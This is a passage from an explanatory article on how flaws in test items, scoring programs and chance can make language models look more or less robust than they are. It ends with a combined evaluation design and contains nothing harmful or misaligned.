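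Collecting more labels for each item exposes this fault. A tester can then report results separately for items with high agreement, where a changed answer is much more likely to be an error. Nie and colleagues also propose comparing a model's probabilities with the proportions of people who chose each label. The models they tested matched these proportions poorly. On MNLI, even the best was about as far from them as a program that gave all three labels equal probability.

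### Answers that the hypothesis gives away

An NLI item is supposed to require both the premise and the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only test checks this by training a classifier that never receives the premise. If the classifier does better than always choosing the most common label, the hypotheses contain shortcuts.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test with a simple program that looks only at which words and pairs of words occur:

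| Test set | Always choosing the most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, same kinds of text as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, other kinds of text | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The cues come from the habits of the workers who wrote the sentences. To write a sentence that followed from a caption, they often made the caption vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or a number with "some". To write a neutral sentence, they added a reason or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad", and neutral sentences also tended to be longer. To write a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or described somebody sleeping, which rules out most other activities. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their example about two dogs in a field gave "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest cues for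 that label.

Shortcuts make a model look better at inference than it is, but their effect on robustness scores depends on which text is edited. If an attacker rewrites only the premises of SNLI, the hypothesis-only program still scores 67.0%, so it looks perfectly robust even though it never reads them. An edit that removes the cue it relies on from the hypothesis makes the program look fragile, even if a person would hardly notice the change.

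Gururangan and colleagues also split the test items into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only program got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, an NLI model that reads both sentences, scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI items and 71.3% on the hard ones. On MNLI, it scored about 86% and 59%. ESIM was still well above chance on the hard items, so it wasn't relying on cues in the hypothesis alone.

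The hard items aren't a clean test of inference either, because their cues point to the wrong label. Removing easy items can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a tester deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word then signals that the label is not contradiction. They suggest balancing the cues instead, so that "no" appears equally often with each label.

Having a language model write the items makes the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B a third of the captions from SNLI's training set and almost the same instructions that SNLI's workers received. BERT, trained on the hypotheses alone, scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sets and 72% on SNLI.

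The machine-written sentences were more repetitive than those written by people. In GPT-4's training set of 133,629 pairs, the word "swimming" appeared about 16,000 times, and 92% of the time the label was contradiction. Evidently, GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by saying its subjects were swimming. A simple classifier that used only ten words labeled more than 60% of each machine-written set correctly, while on SNLI it barely beat always choosing the most common label.

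Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, slightly more than the 92.7% for SNLI, so a check for wrong labels would have missed the fault. They tested older models and deliberately left the output unfiltered, whereas many developers filter such text before using it. Their results therefore don't show that all machine-written items are bad, but they are a reason to run a hypothesis-only test on such items.

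### Items selected because a model failed them

One way to get rid of easy items is to keep only those that a model gets wrong. That model's score is then low by construction. Here is an invented example with three models and 1,000 items:

| Model | Correct on all 1,000 items | Correct on the 200 items that A got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 70% |

A and B are equally accurate, but B correctly answers half of the items A failed, so it looks far better on the selected items. If the tester had selected B's failures instead, B would have scored 0% and A 50%. C is the least accurate of the three, yet it scores highest on the selected items because it rarely fails the same items as A.

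Bowman and Dahl's main criticism of selecting items that an earlier model gets wrong is that a new model can top the ranking by making different errors, even if it doesn't make fewer. The items that would expose its errors aren't in the test. They suggest that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the data on which the earlier model was trained. Selection can also remove whole skills from a test. If the earlier model handles negation well, few items about negation remain, and a new model that can't handle it loses few points.

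ANLI's results fit this account. Nie and colleagues, the team that built ANLI, trained a RoBERTa model on ANLI alone and tested it with and without the premises:

| Test set | With premises | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 (aimed at BERT) | 71.3% | 51.0% |
| ANLI round 2 (aimed at RoBERTa) | 43.3% | 42.6% |
| ANLI round 3 (aimed at RoBERTa) | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| MNLI | about 86% | 52–55% |

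RoBERTa clearly used the premises on MNLI and on round 1, but they were almost no help on the items chosen to fool it. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the later rounds, which is surely part of it, since the writers also had more tries. But we can't tell from these numbers whether the items are hard for any model or just for RoBERTa.

There is still a good case for adversarial collection. Standard benchmarks contain many easy items, so they need far more items to tell good models apart. Bowman and Dahl note that going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but detecting it takes about a hundred times as many items. They also accept that adversarial selection can remove items that are easy only because of a shortcut. Searching for a model's failures is also the obvious way to find out whether it has any weaknesses. But using the resulting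 items to rank models causes problems.

As an alternative, Bowman and Dahl propose using ordinary benchmarks for routine comparisons and holding occasional competitions in which people attack several systems. Each system would be scored on how hard it was to find valid items that fool it, so each would face attacks designed for it.

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, demonstrated in October 2025 how much the choice of target matters. They used 285 questions from MMLU and three small downloadable models. One attack, BAE, replaces words with alternatives suggested by BERT, and the researchers guided it by the target model's probabilities for the four answers. Each row of the table gives all three models' accuracy on the questions altered to fool one of them:

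| Target of the attack | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Mistral 7B | 47% | 68% | 64% |
| Qwen2 7B | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 69% | 53% |

The targeted model always lost the most points. Qwen2 scored highest on the original questions, but when it was the target, it fell 8 points behind Llama. When Llama was the target, it dropped to Mistral's level.

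Dubrovsky and colleagues then added a rule that accepted an edit only if the target model got the question wrong and the other two models still got it right. When the attack targeted Mistral, Mistral's accuracy fell to 46%, while Qwen2 stayed at 74% and Llama rose to 71%. For the other two targets, some of the published figures with this rule cover only college chemistry. The researchers also trained a model to write selective paraphrases, which lowered the newer Qwen2.5 7B's score by 10 points, to 71%, and affected the other two models much less.

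Some of the edits may be at fault. Dubrovsky and colleagues checked meaning automatically but report no human check. They also describe edits that put out-of-place words, such as "altitude", into technical questions. But a general loss of meaning doesn't easily explain why the damage depended on the target.

They also compared models of different sizes and suggested that larger ones may be disproportionately sensitive. Llama 3.2 11B, for example, lost 17 points while the 3B version lost 8. But the largest model in each comparison was the target, and the 3B version also lost 17 points when it was the target.

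Readers can detect this fault only if they know which model the testers used to select or create the items. Testers can compare models fairly by leaving that model out, or by attacking each model separately with the same number of tries.

### Items the model has already seen

Benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in models' training data. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) describes two ways this can raise a score. A model can memorise the answers, or it can learn regularities of the benchmark from similar examples without getting better at reasoning in general. The paper cites a study in which further training on the practice portions of question-answering and comprehension datasets doubled the performance of several models.

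Memorisation can make a model look fragile by raising its clean accuracy. Suppose a model would get 70% of unfamiliar questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of a benchmark, and recalls them only when the wording is exact. Its clean accuracy is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70%, or 76%. After a rewording, its accuracy falls to 70%. The 6-point drop comes from losing the memorised answers that had inflated the clean score, not from a failure to understand the new wording.

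Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, tried to use such losses to detect overfitting, which here means a dependence on a benchmark's particular wording. Their Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector has a language model rephrase each question and leaves the answer options alone. It then counts two kinds of item: b, those a model gets right only in the original wording, and c, those it gets right only in the new wording. McNemar's test combines the two:

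χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If the wording made no difference on average, b and c would be about equal. A value above 3.84 would then occur by chance less than 5% of the time. When the value exceeds 3.84 and b is larger than c, the detector classifies the model as overfit.

Cohen-Inger and colleagues applied it to MMLU, with one set of questions rephrased by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and another by a DeepSeek model. OpenAI's o3 checked the new questions for changes in meaning and found problems in 1–2% of them, which the researchers corrected. People also reviewed about 20% of the questions, focusing on the most doubtful ones. Of the 27 downloadable models in the main results, 22 did noticeably worse on Haiku's version and 20 on DeepSeek's. The average drops across all models were 2.15% and 1.87%.

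These drops are real but small. MMLU has roughly 14,000 questions, enough for the test to detect very small drops. If the rewording changes whether 1,200 answers are right, the test can detect a difference between b and c as small as 68, which is less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

The bigger problem is the word "overfit", because McNemar's test can show that the original wording was easier for a model but not why. The model might have memorised the original wording, it might have trouble with the new wording in general, or the rephrased questions might be slightly less clear.

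Cohen-Inger and colleagues found that larger models lost more. Their fitted curve for Haiku's version implies a drop of about 1.3% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 3.3% for one with 27 billion. They suspect that larger models depend more on familiar wording, which is plausible because larger models memorise more. But larger models also start with more correct answers to lose, as the researchers acknowledge. They report similar trends on GPQA, which they chose partly because its questions are less likely to have leaked into training data. If leakage caused most of the loss, the drop on GPQA should have been noticeably smaller.

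New questions provide a better test of memorisation. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a new set of problems written to resemble it. No model could have memorised those. Here are four models with similar scores on GSM8K:

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
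| Llama 2 70B | 53.8% | 51.6% | 2.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 54.1% | 46.4% | 7.7 |
| Phi-2 | 56.9% | 49.5% | 7.4 |
| Xwin-Math 7B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 10.1 |

All four models lost some accuracy, which could mean that the new problems are slightly harder. But extra difficulty doesn't easily explain why Xwin-Math lost nearly five times as many points as Llama 2 on the same problems. The study concludes that some model families, including Mistral and Phi, are overfit to GSM8K, while others show little or no sign of it. The comparison can't establish whether a model had been trained on the GSM8K problems themselves or on many similar ones. These models are now old, so the figures illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

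A tester can separate memorisation from trouble with rewording by combining the two designs. The table gives invented scores for two models that lose the same amount when someone rewords an old benchmark:

| Model | Old items, original wording | Old items, reworded | New items, original wording | New items, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has memorised some old items | 76% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Has trouble with the rewording | 76% | 70% | 76% | 70% |

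On the old items alone, the two models are indistinguishable. On new items, rewording costs the first model nothing and the second model 6 points. The part of a loss that memorisation explains is therefore roughly

loss from rewording old items − loss from rewording new items

provided that the new items are about as hard as the old ones and the rewording is of the same kind. Cohen-Inger and colleagues measured only the loss on old items, and the GSM1k comparison left the wording of its new items alone, so neither study can make this subtraction.

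## How can scoring and chance imitate fragility?

Even when a test question is sound, a model's score can fall after an edit that didn't make the question harder for it. The scoring program may misread more replies to the edited version. Testers also often score only one reply per version, so the model may happen to get the original right and the edited version wrong.

### Two ways to score a reply

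Suppose the train question becomes multiple choice, with the options A (3:40), B (3:50), C (4:00) and D (4:10). In one common scoring method, a program reads the probability the model gives to each letter as the next piece of text and records the most probable letter as the model's answer, without letting the model write anything.

This works if the prompt ends with "Answer:". It can go wrong if the prompt asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", as these invented probabilities show:

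| End of the prompt | A | B | C | D | Other text | Program records | Model would write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" | 2% | 90% | 4% | 1% | 3% | B | "B" |
| Request for "I have chosen option [choice]" | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.3% | A | "I have chosen option B" |

With the second prompt, nearly all the probability goes to the word "I". The letters share the rest, and their order is weak evidence of which option the model would choose. The program marks the answer wrong even though the model would have answered correctly.

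Another scoring method lets the model write freely, then searches the reply for a pattern, such as "The answer is" followed by a letter. The reply "It gets in at 3:50, so I'd pick B" is correct but doesn't match, and many programs count a reply with no match as wrong. Looser patterns can extract the wrong answer. A rule that takes the last time mentioned would extract 3:10 from "It arrives at 3:50, having left at 3:10."

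The choice of pattern for extracting answers can affect a model's score more than most attacks do. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) used several patterns to score the same replies from Qwen3-8B, a small downloadable model, to GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Accuracy was 90.4% using the last number in each reply, 87.9% using the number after a special marker, and 54.6% using a rule that looked for certain phrases and equals signs. Extraction can still be reliable if someone checks it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that its patterns read 98.5% of 200 sampled replies correctly.

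Pattern matching can also mark a reply correct by accident. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a program that compared only the first character of the extracted text with the correct letter. When the program found no marked answer, it used the whole reply, so any reply beginning with "Answer" counted as choosing option A.

A scoring error imitates fragility only if it becomes more common after an edit. Let a be the true share of right replies, s the share of right replies that the program marks right, and f the share of wrong replies that it marks right. Then

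measured accuracy = a × s + (1 − a) × f

If s and f stay the same, the measured loss is the true loss multiplied by (s − f), so constant errors make a model look more robust than it is. But suppose f is zero and a model is right 90% of the time both before and after an edit. If the edit changes how the model phrases its replies, so that s drops from 98% to 90%, measured accuracy falls 7.2 points, from 88.2% to 81%, entirely because of the scoring.

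### Letting a language model judge

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises in this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates changed the instructions, the option labels and the requested answer format, but not the question. They scored the replies by the usual rules and again with a judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

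The clearest case is Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. When a program scored it by comparing the probabilities of the options, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so under the worst template the program was probably not detecting the model's choice at all. When the judge did the scoring, the standard deviation was half a percentage point.

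The ranking of the models also became steadier. The table gives the average correlation between the rankings of four downloadable models under different templates. A value of 1 means the order never changed.

| Benchmark | Option probabilities | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

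On GPQA, the ranking changed a good deal even when the judge scored the answers, so scoring doesn't fully explain the changes. A judge isn't always necessary. For MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent produced rankings as stable as the judge's, at about 0.96 for all seven models.

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The model was right under every template or wrong under every template for 73% of the questions overall, with 86% on ARC-Challenge but only 52% on GPQA.

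At least one template changed the result on 27% of the questions. This figure makes the model look less stable than it is, because each question had twelve chances to show a difference. If every answer had an independent 2.6% chance of differing from the model's usual result on that question, about 27% of the questions would show at least one difference. Changing the template therefore does little harm on average, but someone free to choose the worst template for each question could still do some harm.

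### Can the judge be wrong?

A judge that accepted every reply would make every model look perfectly stable, so steady scores don't show that a judge is accurate. The judge's agreement with the students' majority verdict is better evidence. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, that agreement was 0.92 overall. It was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, which asks for short free-form answers about stories, but the students agreed with one another about as poorly there, at 0.69.

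A judge can also add instability. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own ARC answers, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 2 points across templates, compared with half a point when OpenAI's GPT-4o mini judged them. Some of the variation under self-judging therefore probably came from the judge.

Judges are less consistent when they have no correct answer to compare with. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models chose the better of two replies, 20 times per question, using two judging prompts with the same meaning. One judge's majority verdict was the same under both prompts on eight of ten questions, and the other's on seven. Ten questions is a very small sample, but a judge used to test sensitivity to wording clearly shouldn't be very sensitive to wording itself.

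There is also a reasonable case for counting unreadable replies as wrong. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) does so because these failures partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. A badly formatted answer is also useless to a program that has to read it. But formatting an answer as requested and working out what follows from a text are different skills, and a single score can't separate them.

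Leaving out unreadable replies can also distort the results, because it hides real failures when an edit makes a model produce nonsense. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tested whether rewording yes/no questions about medical images changed models' answers, excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of replies because they were unreadable. A tester can avoid both problems by reporting the share of unreadable replies separately for each version of the question.

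### Why Brittlebench found larger losses

Hua and colleagues changed only the text around the questions, while *Brittlebench* also damaged the questions themselves. The two studies mostly agree about rewording. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5 when the prompt had no worked examples, but Llama 3.1 70B lost up to 4.25 points when it did.

Some of Brittlebench's other losses may be due to scoring. Brittlebench told models to put their answer letter between two markers and scored only the text between them. When the prompt included worked examples and was wrapped in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Guessing would give 20–25% on most of the questions, so the scorer probably couldn't read many of the model's replies.

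Scoring explains less of the damage from misspellings, deleted words and extra spaces. Claude Opus 4.5 lost an average of 5.1 points to these three edits in the main results. In the separate analysis that left out unreadable replies, it still lost 2.8 points when it answered without chain of thought. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that scoring accounts for only part of the loss.

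### What chance can do

Most language models choose each token partly at random, so they can give different answers to exactly the same text. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on every item, whatever the wording. If a tester runs the original questions once and the reworded ones once, four things can happen on each item:

| Original | Reworded | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
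| right | wrong | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% |
| wrong | right | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |

The model's answers change between right and wrong on 18% of the items, even though the rewording had no effect. Overall accuracy stays at about 90% because the changes in the two directions cancel out. The attack success rate includes only the answers that went from right to wrong, as a share of those that were right at first, so it is 9 ÷ 90, or 10%. The same illusion arises whenever a tester first selects the items a model got right, because some of those answers were lucky and the model won't always get those items right again.

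More tries make the model look more fragile. This model would answer all twelve versions correctly for only about 28% of the items (0.9¹²). A search that submits 60 harmless rewordings of one question will almost certainly produce at least one wrong answer, and may report that wording as a successful attack. The tester can check by submitting both that wording and the original several more times.

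These numbers depend on the model being uncertain about every item. A model that always gets the same 90% of items right also has 90% accuracy, but its answers never change. A tester therefore can't predict instability from accuracy alone.

Chance noticeably affects results. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%) changed between two runs of 14 models. Two runs aren't enough to establish why, since a temporary fault in the service would look the same as ordinary randomness. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options of multiple-choice questions changed closed models' answers about as often as repeating the questions with the options in the same order.

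Raw rates of changed answers can be misleading because a model may also change its answers when the same prompt is repeated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) varied the worked examples given to models before they judged whether portraits were real. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 changed 14.4% and 11.4% of their answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-VL changed only about 7%. But repeating an unchanged prompt changed nearly as many of the two GPT models' answers as new examples did. For Claude and Qwen, new examples changed 3.4 to 4.5 times as many answers as repetition did, so the examples had a clearer effect on the models that had looked more stable.

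### Separating an effect from noise

The simplest control is to run the original text again and count how many answers change. Only changes beyond that number are evidence that the edit had an effect.

Repeating a prompt may still be too weak a control for testing whether an edit's particular content mattered, since any rewording might have had the same effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore also compared targeted edits with neutral paraphrases. Of 14 effects detected against repeated prompts, 12 were not detected against paraphrases. The paraphrase comparison also used a stricter statistical standard, so the choice of control explains only part of the difference.

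Even when an average loss is real, its measured size has a margin of error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 original items right and 870 of the edited ones, a loss of 3 percentage points. If the tester treats the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 points.

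A paired test uses the fact that both versions come from the same items. Let b be the number of items that went from right to wrong, c the number that went from wrong to right, and n the total. Then

standard error of the loss = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured loss. If b is 50 and c is 20, it runs from 1.4 to 4.6 points, which is much narrower than the unpaired interval. If the model is more erratic, with b at 110 and c at 80, the loss is still 3 points, but the interval is nearly as wide as the unpaired one. Averaging several runs of each version reduces this noise.

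Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, worked out how much the two improvements help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks. The table gives the smallest difference between two typical models that would count as statistically significant:

| Analysis | One run | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring that the questions are the same | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired by question | 8 points | 2–4 points |

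Many of the losses that robustness studies report are smaller than 8 points, so a single run on a set this small could easily miss them or produce them by chance. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over extra runs reduces only the prediction noise, so the tester needs more questions to reduce the data noise.

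### When the robustness test is itself fragile

A published attack success rate can also depend heavily on what counts as a success. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) examined five attacks on 19 models trained for specific tasks. The attacks included TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which misspells words.

Gupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model answered wrongly, the edit left the correct label unchanged, and the text got past a detector, a separate program trained to recognise altered text. Under these criteria, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 94.9% to 6% on MNLI's inference items. DeepWordBug's rate fell by 51.5 points on MNLI and 20.3 points on AGNews, a test of sorting news by topic.

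The drop has two separate causes. Some edits changed the correct label, which makes them faulty test items, and others were caught by a detector, a defence that most of the original studies didn't include. On MNLI, three of the attacks, apparently including TextFooler, changed the correct label about 40% of the time. Removing that share from TextFooler's 94.9% would leave roughly 57%, so the detector probably caused most of the remaining fall. Gupta and colleagues had trained the detector on TextFooler's own edits, which made that attack especially easy to catch.

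Their label check was imperfect as well. GPT-4 judged whether the correct label had changed, on 100 examples from each dataset, and they estimate that it was wrong 10–20% of the time. The 6% therefore means that the attack rarely produced text that was fair, fooled the model and escaped this particular detector, not that GPT2-XL was robust.

Other popular tests were instead too easy. Gupta and colleagues collected 101 pairings of training data and test data from earlier research on robustness. In 14 of them, at least one model scored above 90% on the ordinary test and lost no more than 3 points on the one meant to be difficult. Passing such a test is weak evidence that a new model is robust.

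High scores on ordinary tests didn't guarantee basic skills either. All 19 models scored above 89% at recognising duplicate questions, but one model's overall accuracy was only 51% on a checklist of 53 simple tests for that task, which covered skills such as handling negation and the order of events.

### A design that separates resilience from artefact

No single precaution deals with all these faults, but a tester can combine several. Each test item, such as the train question, would have an original version, a version with a small edit that preserves the answer ("The trian leaves at 3:10"), and a version with a similarly small edit that changes the answer ("50 minutes" in place of "40 minutes").

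| Part of the design | What the tester does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Validated answer-preserving edits | Has several people answer both versions without knowing which is the original, and drops items where their answers differ | The edit changed the correct answer or made the question unclear |
| Matched edits that change the answer | Checks that the model changes its answer when it should | The model looks stable because it ignores part of the text |
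| Unpublished items | Writes new questions and keeps them private until the test is over | The model had memorised the original wording |
| Repeated runs | Runs every version several times, including the original | The answers changed by chance |
| Two scoring methods | Uses both pattern matching and a language-model judge, and has people read the replies on which they differ | The edit changed the form of the reply and not the answer |
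| Independent inference test | Measures NLI accuracy on separate items with few shortcuts | Inference skill and robustness correlate because one test measured both |
| Control for clean accuracy | Compares models by effective robustness, the gap between a model's accuracy under attack and the accuracy expected from its clean score | A model leads under attack only because it knew more answers to begin with |

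Controlling for clean accuracy matters even when a study counts changed answers instead of points lost. If a model answers four versions of every item and 95% of its answers are right, it can be right on some versions and wrong on others for at most 20% of the items, because each of those items needs at least one wrong answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* derives a limit of this kind and also finds that more accurate models changed their answers less often even where the limit had no effect.

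With results from many models, the tester could fit

accuracy under attack = k + m × clean accuracy + r × inference skill

and look at r. If r is clearly above zero, models with better inference do better under attack than their clean accuracy predicts. The tester should measure clean accuracy on different runs from those used to select any items, so that lucky answers don't turn into apparent losses.

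The models would still need to be of similar size and training. More items and runs make each model's scores more precise, but with only ten models, r would have a wide confidence interval even if the scores were exact.
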